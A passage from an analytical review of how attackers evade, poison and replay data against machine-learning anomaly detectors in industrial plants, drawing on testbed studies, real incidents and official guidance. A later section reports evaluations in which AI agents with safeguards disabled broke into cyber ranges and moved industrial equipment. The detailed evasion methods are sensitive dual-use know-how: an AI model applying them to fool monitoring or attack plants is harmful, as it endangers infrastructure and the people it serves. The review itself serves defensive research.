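The LSTM autoencoder's scores aren't directly comparable with those of the other detectors. It trained on a continuous stretch of normal data and classified sequences of 30 samples, counting a sequence as an attack if any sample in it was one. The researchers added the attack samples to the end of that stretch, so some training sequences probably combined moments from different attacks. That wouldn't happen if somebody forgot to label one attack. The researchers also tuned both autoencoders partly for performance under similarity-targeted injection, but left most of the other detectors at their default settings.

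The test was lenient in another respect, because the researchers chose a new alarm threshold after each contamination using clean, labelled data that included attacks. A plant would rarely have such data, and a fault in its archive could also affect the data it used for calibration.

Nobody optimised the contamination against a particular detector. The low losses for PCA therefore show that it tolerates careless archiving, not that it would withstand an attacker who knows the plant uses it. As Ozbek and colleagues note, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in 2009 that deliberate poisoning can distort PCA-based detectors.

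## Do evasion results hold in a running plant?

Most of the evasion studies described so far altered stored recordings. In 2024, Erba and colleagues pointed out that this in effect assumes an attacker who can observe and change data anywhere in the plant, in real time, with no delay and no limit on computing power.

In an edited recording, the plant also does not respond to the attack. If an attacker falsifies the tank level that a controller uses to run its pumps, the recorded pump behavior stays the same, and no message arrives late or causes an error.

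### Three positions in the network

Engineers commonly divide an industrial network into levels, with the controllers near the bottom, supervisory systems above them and plant-wide systems above those. Erba and colleagues consider an attacker at each level.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide level | readings from the whole plant | any reading on its way to the detector |
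| Supervisory level of one area | data from that area's controllers, and from other areas that exchange control data with it | the same data |
| One controller | messages to and from that controller | the readings it sends out |

The strongest results on edited recordings assume the plant-wide position. Erba and colleagues illustrate a narrower position with a network of three controllers. The attacker controls the first, and the physical attack disturbs sensors at the first and the second. The attacker can rewrite what the first controller reports, but the second still reports the disturbance. The one-controller results from edited recordings come closest to this case, although in most of them the attacker could still observe the whole plant.

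An attacker can also work below all three positions, at the sensor or between the sensor and the controller. From there, the attacker can't send one value to the controller and another to the detector.

### A live test on WADI

In their 2020 study, Erba and colleagues also ran their detector on the live WADI testbed. They trained it on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors read every ten seconds, and averaged its error over five minutes. They then manipulated the testbed's actuators to repeat five attacks from the WADI recording.

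Without concealment, the detector caught the four manipulations that lasted 1, 2, 4 and 22 minutes but missed the fifth, which lasted 10 minutes. With concealment, it caught none, whether the false readings came from the white-box search or the black-box autoencoder. The test therefore shows successful concealment in four cases, since the detector missed the fifth manipulation even without it.

During seven hours of undisturbed operation, the detector gave two false alarms of ten minutes each, so it was wrong almost 5% of the time, compared with 1% on the WADI recording. Even so, the four detections were probably not luck, because at that rate one would expect only about 0.2 false alarms to start during the 39 minutes of manipulation.

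The test also showed that an attacker can compute false readings fast enough. Even the slower white-box search had ten seconds for each step, though it would have less time in a plant that samples more often.

However, Erba and colleagues only simulated the falsification. They calculated false values while the plant was running and gave them to the detector, without altering messages on the testbed's network. Their attacker could also change every reading, so the test doesn't cover attackers who can change only some of them. They cite an earlier demonstration in which a compromised controller hid a plant's real state from the supervisory system, so delivering false readings is possible. The WADI test doesn't show how well that would work against this detector.

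They didn't report a live test of replay, either, although it had done as well as the white-box search on the WADI recording.

### Knowing the future and altering the past

Some attacks on recordings could not take place in a plant at all, because they change readings that the detector has already received.

Suppose a detector predicts the tank level at 10:05 from the levels at 10:00 to 10:04, and a physical attack has made the 10:05 level abnormal. An attacker editing a recorded file can adjust the five earlier levels until the prediction matches the abnormal level. In a running plant, however, the supervisory system has already stored those levels and the detector has already checked them. The attacker would have had to know at 10:00 what the level would be at 10:05, or would have to rewrite the archive afterwards and leave it inconsistent.

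In a 2024 study, Erba and colleagues checked nine published attacks for this and similar problems. Most of these attacks appear in earlier sections. An exception is Niazazari and Livani's attack on a detector that treats a block of power-grid readings as an image, with one pixel for each sensor at each moment.

| Attack | What the attacker would need in a plant |
|---|---|
| Replay | recorded normal readings |
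| Erba and colleagues, 2020 | recorded normal readings, plus a copy of the detector for the white-box search |
| Erba and Tippenhauer, crude signals | recorded normal readings |
| Erba and Tippenhauer, white-box method of 2023 | a copy of the detector |
| Anthi and colleagues | data from attacks on the plant |
| Li and colleagues | data from attacks on the plant, and its exact physical constraints |
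| Jia and colleagues | future readings, or changes to stored ones |
| Niazazari and Livani | future readings, or changes to stored ones |
| Zizzo and colleagues | an accurate forecast of the plant under attack |

Attack data are hard to collect because the attacker has to attack the plant to get them, which is likely to raise the alarm. Predicting the data instead is also hard, because a model trained on normal operation is unreliable outside the normal range. The attacker might use data from a similar plant or a simulator, but a surrogate model trained on such data may imitate the real detector poorly.

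Erba and colleagues also consider it impractical for an attacker to learn the plant's physical constraints. This seems too strong for the simplest constraints. Anyone who knows how three power lines meet also knows that the current flowing into the junction must equal the current flowing out.

Apart from ordinary replay, all the attacks that passed the check came from Erba and colleagues. They designed one of these, the 2023 white-box method, to address the problem of time. It changes only the latest readings, not those the detector has already received. It also works on detectors that have no gradient to follow, such as a set of rules. They report that it evaded several published detectors.

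The limits on time therefore rule out particular methods and leave the attacker with less room to plan, but they don't make evasion impossible.

### Twenty-five concealed runs in an emulated network

Erba and colleagues then tried concealment in the emulated version of C-Town, BATADAL's water network. The detector was again an autoencoder. They recorded eight disruptions without concealment and made 25 concealed runs, using three methods:

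- value replay, which replaces a reading with an earlier one;
- message replay, which sends an entire earlier message again;
- learned concealment, which uses the black-box autoencoder from 2020 and can alter every reading.

The table shows recall for each disruption of tanks T1, T2, T4 and T7. Where a replay cell has two figures, the attacker replayed one reading in the first run and three in the second.

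| Disruption | No concealment | Value replay | Message replay | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T7 runs low, pumps switched off directly | 0.86 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.81 |
| T7 runs low, controller misled by a false level | 1.00 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| T1 overfilled for 31 hours | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| T1 overfilled for 94 hours | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| T2 overflows, 94 hours | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 | – |
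| T2 overflows, 100 hours | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| T4 overflows, controller misled by a false level | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | – |
| T4 overflows, pumps switched on directly | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.92 | – |

Concealment did little to hide the disruptions that the detector caught well. Wherever recall was at least 0.86 without concealment, it stayed at 0.80 or above with concealment. The learned method's largest effect on these disruptions was to lower recall from 1.00 to 0.80.

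Recall rose in seven of the 25 runs, although in three of these it rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Replaying the level of T1 together with three related readings raised recall from 0.35 to 0.47. As in the edited recordings, recall rose because a few old readings contradicted the current ones.

When the attacker replayed the messages for several readings at once, the network produced errors that would not appear in an edited file. Some readings repeated the old values as planned, while others froze at their last value. In all four runs where this happened, recall was lower than with value replay of the same readings. During the longer overflow of T2, recall was 0.05 with message replay and 0.32 with value replay. The false positive rate was also 0.05, so the detector flagged the overflow no more often than it flagged normal operation.

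The errors helped the attacker by accident, so relying on them would be risky. They arose in the emulator's communication software, and real equipment might respond differently. The errors may also attract attention, particularly if the plant also has a network-based detector.

Recall also depended on how the attacker caused the disruption. It was 0.86 when the attacker made T7 run low by switching off its pumps, and 1.00 when the attacker did so by sending the controller a false level, because the false level went outside its normal range. Duration mattered too. The 31-hour attack on T1 went unnoticed, but the tank never overflowed, so the attacker had little to conceal.

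### Why these figures don't match the earlier ones

The same learned method had reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.14 on the simulated BATADAL data. Too many other things changed between the two experiments to conclude that a realistic network makes concealment much harder.

The emulated network has different variables and training data. The detector had new settings and flagged 3% to 9% of normal data in these runs, up from 1% before. The earlier figure covers all 14 attacks, while each figure in the table covers one disruption. When the attacker misled a controller with a false level, the learned method also received that false level as input and altered it to look normal.

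For a fair comparison, Erba and colleagues would have to edit the recordings of the eight unconcealed disruptions with the same method and compare the results with the runs on the emulated network. They don't report doing this. Their results show that concealment can fail under more realistic conditions, but not how much of the failure is due to the network.

The emulation also made the learned method easier to carry out than it would be in a real plant. The researchers paused the simulation until the attacker had received all the readings and calculated the replacements, whereas a real plant would keep running.

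### When the controller receives the same false data

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker could send one set of values to the controllers and another to the detector. In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai studied an attacker who controls only sensors, so the controllers and the detector receive the same false readings. These readings must make the controller cause damage while staying close to the values the detector predicts. Kravchik and Shabtai consider this attacker more realistic, because sensors are often spread over a large area while the controller is in a protected building.

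They gave the attacker every other advantage, including full knowledge of the detector, control of several sensors and time to prepare. They selected 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor values and searched for versions the detector would accept. The search could adjust a whole sequence of readings at once, which meant assuming that the attacker also knew future readings.

One of these attacks fakes a high level reading for the stage 3 tank so that the controller drains it. When the detector, a convolutional network, monitored only that level, the search succeeded: the reported level stayed high and the detector's prediction followed it closely. After Kravchik and Shabtai added one more variable to the detector, the search could avoid an alarm only by dropping the false high level, so the controller would not have drained the tank. The results were the same with autoencoders.

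Other attacks were even harder to hide. The search failed to hide a false flow reading in stage 4, even though the detector monitored nothing else. When the researchers limited each change to 0.05 on the rescaled readings, the search failed in every experiment. Adding random noise to the detector's input also made evasion harder, because the attacker couldn't know the noise in advance.

Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physics and the controllers' own logic leave the attacker few options. This is plausible, but their failure to find suitable readings doesn't prove that none exist. They had no access to the testbed, tried only attacks from the SWaT recording, and couldn't check how the plant would have responded. Feng and colleagues did use small shifts in the readings to mislead a controller and a detector at the same time, and Kravchik and colleagues later did so with larger shifts after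 poisoning the detector's training data.

Results from the emulated C-Town offer some support. When the attacker misled the controllers of tanks T7 and T4 with false levels but did not separately conceal the attack, the detector flagged every attack step. However, the false levels were crude, and nobody had tuned them to evade the detector.

Researchers have started to separate test scenarios in which only the supervisory records look normal from those in which a false value changes the controller's decisions. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* includes both kinds, with two scenarios of the second. All of them are still edited SWaT data, built on 30 minutes of normal operation.

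### Delayed messages on a physical testbed

Hardware tests of evasion remain rare. Ennaji and colleagues note that earlier work on concealment changes the values that field devices report but not their timing. In the most detailed recent hardware test, reported in *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026), the attacker leaves the values alone and delays messages between a controller and its field devices to wear out valves and pumps and gradually spoil the product.

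The testbed is a small plant that uses commercial industrial equipment to mix liquids from two tanks in a third. The attacker consists of two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One controls when the attacker acts and for how long, and the other controls which messages it delays. Both are rewarded for disrupting the process and penalized for being conspicuous.

Pasikhani and colleagues trained the attacker in a simulation, where it could practise on detectors without consequences. They then ran it on the physical testbed against five new network-based detectors, all neural networks, which used different inputs from the ones it had practised on. The table shows the results for the slower and more cautious of two strategies.

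| Attacker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays, no attempt to hide | 0.84–0.99 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.51 |
| Partial knowledge of the detector | 0.28–0.37 | 0.54–0.56 |
| White-box | 0.001 or less | 0.52–0.75 |

Only the white-box attacker escaped almost completely. The detectors flagged 70% of the black-box attacker's traffic, but this recall understates the defender's problem. Precision was 0.51, so almost half of the flagged data were normal. If attacks made up half of the test data, the detectors also flagged about 68% of normal traffic, which is hardly better than guessing.

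Some of this loss may come from detectors performing poorly under new conditions rather than from the attack itself. The final tests deliberately changed the process dynamics, noise and inputs, whereas the figures for random delays come from the first stage of the study. Running the random delays again under the final test conditions would help to separate the two effects.

The physical damage was modest with the settings that Pasikhani and colleagues chose. Actuators went through 7.9% more cycles and throughput fell by 4.1%. These figures come from validation data on which average recall was only 0.12, so they don't describe what the black-box attacker achieved on the testbed.

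Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to work best in processes such as dosing, blending and filtration, where storage and normal variation can mask small delays. In fast motion control or safety systems, a delay of even milliseconds might be noticeable. They did not study detectors based on physical rules, which might pick up the effect on the tanks even if the traffic seemed normal.

### Detection in a real facility

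Whether evasion results hold in a running plant also depends on how well the detector works before anyone tries to evade it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on data from a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The facility has 143 data channels, and its data were not recorded for a security study.

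He added the same kinds of disturbance to both datasets, scaled to each channel's normal behaviour. He then capped each detector's false positive rate at 0.1%, which allows about three false alarms a day with a reading every 30 seconds. The table gives the best recall among the classical statistical methods and among the neural networks for disturbances that stay within each channel's permitted range.

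| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sensors become less precise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Related readings moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
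| Replay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural networks lost nearly all their recall on the real data. An attacker might not need to hide from such a detector, so a study that starts from a recall of 0.9 in simulation could greatly exaggerate how much work evasion takes. The classical methods' performance dropped far less, except on the oscillating flow. Detectors that did relatively well on one process tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was moderate, and Blakely doesn't claim it is statistically significant.

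The comparison can't show that simulation itself was the cause, because the two processes also differ. The real facility was in steady operation in 96% of the periods that Blakely labelled, with no startups or shutdowns, and he expects that neural networks might do better in a plant that changes state often. He also tested the detectors on a period from their training data, which may have affected some types of detector more than others.

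Blakely wrote the disturbances into stored data rather than attacking a running plant, so no controller responded to them. He points out that a controller's response could make detection easier by providing another clue, or harder by reducing the original deviation. The disturbances also did not adapt to the detector.

The zeros for replay should be interpreted with particular care because the underlying data came from normal operation, so the replay had no physical attack to hide. When a process stays almost constant, readings from an earlier hour look much like the current ones, and there is little for a detector to flag.

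## What do real attacks on infrastructure show?

Replay, which worked against many detectors on recorded data, also helped conceal Stuxnet, the best-known real attack on an industrial process. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz before its discovery in 2010. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in control-system security, found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the malware's two versions hid the damage in different ways.

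The first version raised the pressure in the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values beforehand and repeated them in a loop during the attack. The second version changed the speed of the rotors. It suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speeds shown to the operators, so their screens kept the last normal values. In the testbed studies' terms, these are a replay and a frozen signal. Neither requires a model of a detector, and Langner describes no machine-learning detector at the plant.

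VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating a customer's computers that kept restarting. The process data hadn't exposed it, but a check for exact repetition might have found the 21-second loop earlier, because real measurement noise doesn't repeat exactly.

### Attacks with visible effects

On 23 December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies cut power to about 225,000 customers. That figure comes from ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial systems, which interviewed the companies' staff. The intruders opened circuit breakers through the companies' own supervisory systems, and an operator at one company watched the cursor move across his screen by itself. A year later, malware called Industroyer sent commands directly to equipment at a substation near Kyiv and caused a blackout of about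 an hour. Customers notice a blackout immediately, so faking normal readings would have gained these attackers little time.

An attack in Norway in April 2025 had smaller effects, and nobody noticed it for four hours. Hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger and released about 500 litres of water a second, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). The riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), so nobody was in danger. The dam mainly serves a fish farm, and officials suspect the hackers got in through a weak password, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

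None of these accounts of the dam mentions falsified readings. If the valve was rarely fully open in normal operation, a simple range check on its position could have raised an alarm within seconds, but the alarm would have helped only if someone was there to receive it.

Process data showed the effects of an attack on a Polish hydropower plant in August 2025. Monitoring systems recorded sharp swings in turbine speed and water level, and periods without electricity production, according to Odessa Journal, a regional news site. At the Tureby-Alkestrup waterworks in Denmark, attackers changed the water pressure until pipes burst and hundreds of homes lost their supply, according to *Safeguarding society’s digital backbone* by the risk-management company DNV.

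### Poland, 29 December 2025

The most detailed recent investigation covers a series of attacks on one winter day. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes most of them in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers.

At the farms, the attackers disabled controllers and communication equipment. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. Cutting off the data is cruder than falsifying it, and a detector at the grid operator could easily flag the missing readings, unless the receiving system kept the last values.

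At the large heat plant, the attackers tried to destroy data on the organisation's computers. Antivirus software didn't recognise their program, but endpoint detection software, which monitors what programs do on each computer, stopped it. The endpoint software had placed decoy files on the machines and reacted when the program began to change them. By then, the program had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried again the same day with a slightly modified version, which also failed. The automated detector that stopped them monitored computers, not sensor readings or industrial traffic.

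CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how attackers stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller heat plant, which supplies about 50,000 people. Staff restored the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and customers kept their heat. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant blamed them for the failure and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others, but it needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

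A process-based machine-learning detector would probably have found nothing before the morning of the 29th, when the turbine stopped and staff could see the problem for themselves. A network-based detector would have had a much better chance, because the attackers had scanned the plant's network eight days earlier and connected to three controllers on Christmas Day. Traffic logs recorded some of this activity, but CERT Polska mentions no alarm.

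The table summarises the main cases. "None reported" means that the accounts cited here mention no falsified readings, which doesn't rule them out.

| Incident | Falsified readings | Detection system described | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, until 2010 | replayed and frozen values | none | antivirus company investigated restarting computers |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | none reported | none | blackout, cursor moving by itself |
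| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | none reported | none | owner discovered it after four hours |
| Polish hydropower plant, August 2025 | none reported | monitoring of turbine and water level | not stated |
| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | none reported, data cut off | none | grid operators lost contact |
| Large Polish heat plant, December 2025 | none reported | endpoint detection software | software blocked the malware |
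| Smaller Polish heat plant, December 2025 | none reported | none, but traffic logs existed | turbine stopped |

### What silence can prove

None of these accounts describes an attacker who computed false readings to evade a machine-learning detector. They cover only a few incidents, so other reports may well describe such a case. Even a complete search of public reports would leave some doubt, because a successful evasion produces data that look normal, and the plant might treat the resulting damage as an equipment fault.

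The smaller Polish heat plant shows how easily this could happen. Its staff blamed a contractor even though the attackers had hidden nothing in the process data. The attackers later destroyed the device they had entered through, and the plant's staff unknowingly erased the controllers' logs by resetting the controllers. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs through a reset.

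Disclosure can also be slow. The SANS Institute reports that Sweden's civil defence minister revealed a failed attack on a thermal power plant about a year after it happened.

A rough calculation shows what silence is worth. Let d be the probability that somebody recognises a concealed attack as an attack, e the probability that enough evidence survives to show how the attacker produced the false readings, and p the probability that investigators publish it. If there have been N such attacks and they are independent of each other, the probability that none is public is

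P = (1 − d × e × p)^N

Suppose, as a guess, that d and e are both 0.3 and p is 0.5. With ten such attacks, P is 0.955^10, or about 0.63, so silence would be more likely than not. With 100 attacks, P falls to about 0.01. Silence is therefore reasonable evidence that computed evasion isn't common, but poor evidence that it has never happened.

It is even weaker evidence about the future, because attackers have had little reason to evade machine-learning detectors if few of the plants they targeted had them.

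### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers overestimate how much mathematics attackers use. Computing gradients here means calculating which small changes most affect a model's output. Their reasoning is that attackers have limited time and money, so they choose the least demanding method that works. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that caused trouble for a commercial machine-learning detector and found simple tricks such as altered company logos.

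The Polish attacks fit this argument. CERT Polska found default passwords on much of the equipment the attackers damaged at the farms. None of the farms' firewalls required multi-factor authentication for remote access. An intruder who can stop a turbine after logging in with a default password doesn't need to study how an autoencoder reproduces the turbine's speed.

The main reply is that attackers evade the defences they expect to face. Stuxnet's operators falsified readings because they wanted to damage centrifuges for months while people watched those readings. The attackers in the large Polish heat plant hid from the defences they expected there. They worked mostly during business hours in the earlier months, used the same remote-access route as the staff, and gave a new firewall rule a name similar to an existing one. If plants relied more on process-based detectors, the same attackers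 would presumably put some effort into falsifying readings.

Both sides can be right because they are describing different attacks. Concealment matters most when the damage takes time, such as wearing out a machine or slowly overfilling a tank. It matters much less when the attacker can cause an outage within minutes and doesn't mind being noticed afterwards.

Even an attacker who needs to hide the attack would probably try replay or frozen values first, since these often worked on the testbeds. Computed readings are worthwhile mainly for a constrained attacker, for whom replay is unreliable. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason to test detectors against crude signals first, but it doesn't justify skipping elaborate ones.

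### Deployment and official advice

There is little public information about how many plants use machine-learning detectors. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with eight partners from seven countries, lists anomaly detection among the established and potential uses of AI in plants. Some modern controllers run small trained models themselves, and other systems analyse industrial and office data together. CISA gives no figures for how common these uses are.

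Plants can buy industrial monitoring products from companies such as Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, which contributed to the guidance. However, *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, a 2026 blog post by the vendor Netresec, describes operators as only beginning to adopt network security monitoring, a category that also includes tools without machine learning. One practical obstacle, according to Lenz and colleagues, is that configuring a detector can require expert knowledge that is hard to find.

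The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in plants generally, from predictive maintenance to language models. Several of its recommendations bear directly on detectors:

- Before buying an AI system, operators should check whether an established technology would meet the need.
- They should know how many false alarms to expect compared with the number of real events.
- Their threat models should include adversarial inputs and data poisoning.
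- Staff should be able to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as separate sensors or what they can see and hear.
- The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI system fails.

The testbed results on simple checks and false alarms support the first two recommendations. CISA also warns that false alarms distract operators and may lead to further mistakes.

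CISA also notes that a central store of operational data could help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. Such data could help the attacker evade detection too, since replay and black-box autoencoder attacks need only recordings of normal operation. The agency therefore prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the industrial network. This protects the plant from a compromised AI system, but the outside copy of the data still needs protection.

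CISA recommends continually updating models with new plant data to reduce errors, but the poisoning experiments show that an attacker can exploit such updates. CISA also recommends access controls and a data integrity programme, but these wouldn't necessarily stop an authorised sensor from sending slightly false readings for weeks.

After the second heat plant attack, CERT Polska recommended more basic measures: changing default passwords, restricting which devices can communicate, and monitoring traffic for departures from the expected pattern. A plant could do this monitoring with fixed rules, since the agency recommends defining in advance which connections the plant needs.

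### How far AI agents get

If evasion requires rare expertise, few attackers can attempt it, though AI systems that carry out attacks themselves could increase that number. The traces of AI use in the Polish attacks were unimpressive. CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written part of a data-destroying script used against a manufacturing company. The code contained nonsensical comments and was slower than overwriting the whole file.

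Tests in 2026 show much greater ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, one of which, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial systems. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, but AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of its industrial skills. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. The range was small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

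A harder test followed in December on AISI's Zero Energy range, which imitates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments and built their own tools to a greater extent than AISI had seen on its earlier ranges.

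Despite its name, Zero Energy contains an office network but no industrial equipment. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

Consultancies and security companies have tested AI on industrial systems more directly, though they sell protection against such attacks. The table shows their results alongside AISI's.

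| Test, 2026 | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Cooling Tower | simulated industrial network, no defenders | completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| AISI, Zero Energy | simulated office network, automated protection only | two models succeeded in every completed run |
| Booz Allen | isolated laboratory with industrial equipment | all objectives met in eight scenarios |
| Frenos | written attack plans, not carried out | three of ten models succeeded in about 90% of attempts |

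In the Booz Allen test, AI models moved physical equipment within minutes. They reached the control network from a compromised device at the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). In another test, Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers that water utilities use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*).

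The Frenos results varied widely between models. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three other models, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. The best foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36%, and the best American one in 5%. Frenos didn't name the models, so it is hard to tell whether the differences reflect ability or refusals to help.

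Developers of downloadable models can't withdraw an attacker's access to them. AISI found that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Capabilities restricted today may be widely available within a year.

A randomised trial found only limited evidence that AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical experience. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, and AISI's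 later results show that newer models have overtaken them. The trial also measured how much AI helps a person, whereas AISI let the models work alone.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier: AI as the Attacker* mentions suspected Chinese actors who had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. These were not attacks on industrial processes.

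The published results cover breaking into networks, planning attacks and operating equipment, but not deceiving a process-based detector. Still, they suggest that a shortage of experts may not protect such detectors. Training an autoencoder on recorded readings is ordinary programming work, and AI models that can build their own tools to attack a hardened network could probably do it.

The other requirements of evasion are harder for AI to remove. An attacker still needs recordings from the target plant, control of enough of its readings and, for some methods, a good forecast of how the plant will behave under attack. Once inside, an AI agent could collect recordings of normal operation over time, but it would have as much difficulty as a person in getting data from attacks.

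## Which defences reduce evasion?

A defence that catches one set of false readings may fail once an attacker knows about it and computes new ones. Researchers have seldom tested defences for industrial detectors against attackers who adapt in this way. When they have, retraining the detector helped only a little. Checks that use readings outside the attacker's control helped more, but they don't stop an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator.

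### Training on altered attacks

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried adversarial training on SWaT by adding altered attacks to the training data. They reported 95% accuracy on attack data not used directly in training.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 88% of SWaT's attack file is normal operation. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, reached 88% accuracy by labelling everything as normal. The best one flagged 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records, a recall of 0.63, and raised no false alarms. A classifier could reach that recall by detecting little besides the 10-hour filtration disruption. The third, a decision tree, flagged 31,973 attack records in its best run and 46 in its worst.

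The attack data were also only partly unseen. Mustafa and colleagues made 112,480 altered samples from the recording they later used for the test. Their method changes the few values that most affect a classifier's output, so many altered samples probably stayed close to test records.

The test used SWaT's original attacks, most of which involved no concealment. Measuring resistance to evasion would require an attacker to compute new alterations against the retrained classifier. Ozbek and colleagues warn in general against treating good scores on unaltered data as evidence of robustness.

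*Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (2025) presents a detector that keeps retraining on automatically generated attacks. Its accuracy was 92.03% on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and 89.59% on a real robotic arm, well above the best alternatives. The attacks were meant to cause dangerous pressures, temperatures and tank levels, or to stop the arm, so the result mainly shows that the detector recognises more kinds of disruption.

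Pasikhani and colleagues came closer to the right test on their liquid-mixing plant. They trained the detectors against an attacker that delays messages, with each side adapting to the other in turn. The table shows the results for five detectors against the more cautious attack strategy.

| Attacker | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 | 0.51 | 0.58–0.61 |
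| Partial knowledge | 0.28–0.37 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.55–0.61 |
| White-box | 0.001 or less | 0.05–0.07 | 0.52–0.75 | 0.64–0.78 |

The training helped most against the attacker with partial knowledge. Recall against the black-box attacker hardly changed, but a smaller share of the alarms was false. The white-box attacker still hid at least 93% of the attack data.

Pasikhani and colleagues compared several defences across all their attack types. Three detectors together had a recall of 0.33. With adversarial training, recall was 0.49 for a fixed attacker and 0.45 for one that kept adapting, and the best combination of defences reached 0.52. They don't give false positive rates for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from raising more alarms. The two adversarially trained detectors in Ghosh and colleagues' study also did badly.

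### Detectors that know only normal operation

Adversarial training suits classifiers that learn from labelled attacks, but most industrial detectors learn only from normal operation. If operators added altered attacks to an autoencoder's training data, it would learn to treat them as normal, just as if an attacker had poisoned the data.

Jia and colleagues avoided this by leaving the detector unchanged and training a second model to recognise altered data. Half of its training data was original and half altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows a neural network's accuracy at this task on SWaT.

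| Trained on | Sensors altered by 1% | Sensors altered by 10% | Sensors by 1%, plus actuators | Sensors by 10%, plus actuators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors altered by 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors altered by 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Sensors by 1%, plus actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sensors by 10%, plus actuators | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network recognised alterations like those it had trained on but often missed smaller ones. Training on the smallest alterations worked best, and a random forest trained that way recognised all four kinds with an accuracy of 0.99. On WADI, a random forest recognised all four kinds whichever one it had trained on. An attacker could still try alterations below 1%, or compute ones that also evade the second model, but Jia and colleagues tested neither. Replay attacks would probably pass too, because they use genuine,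 unaltered readings.

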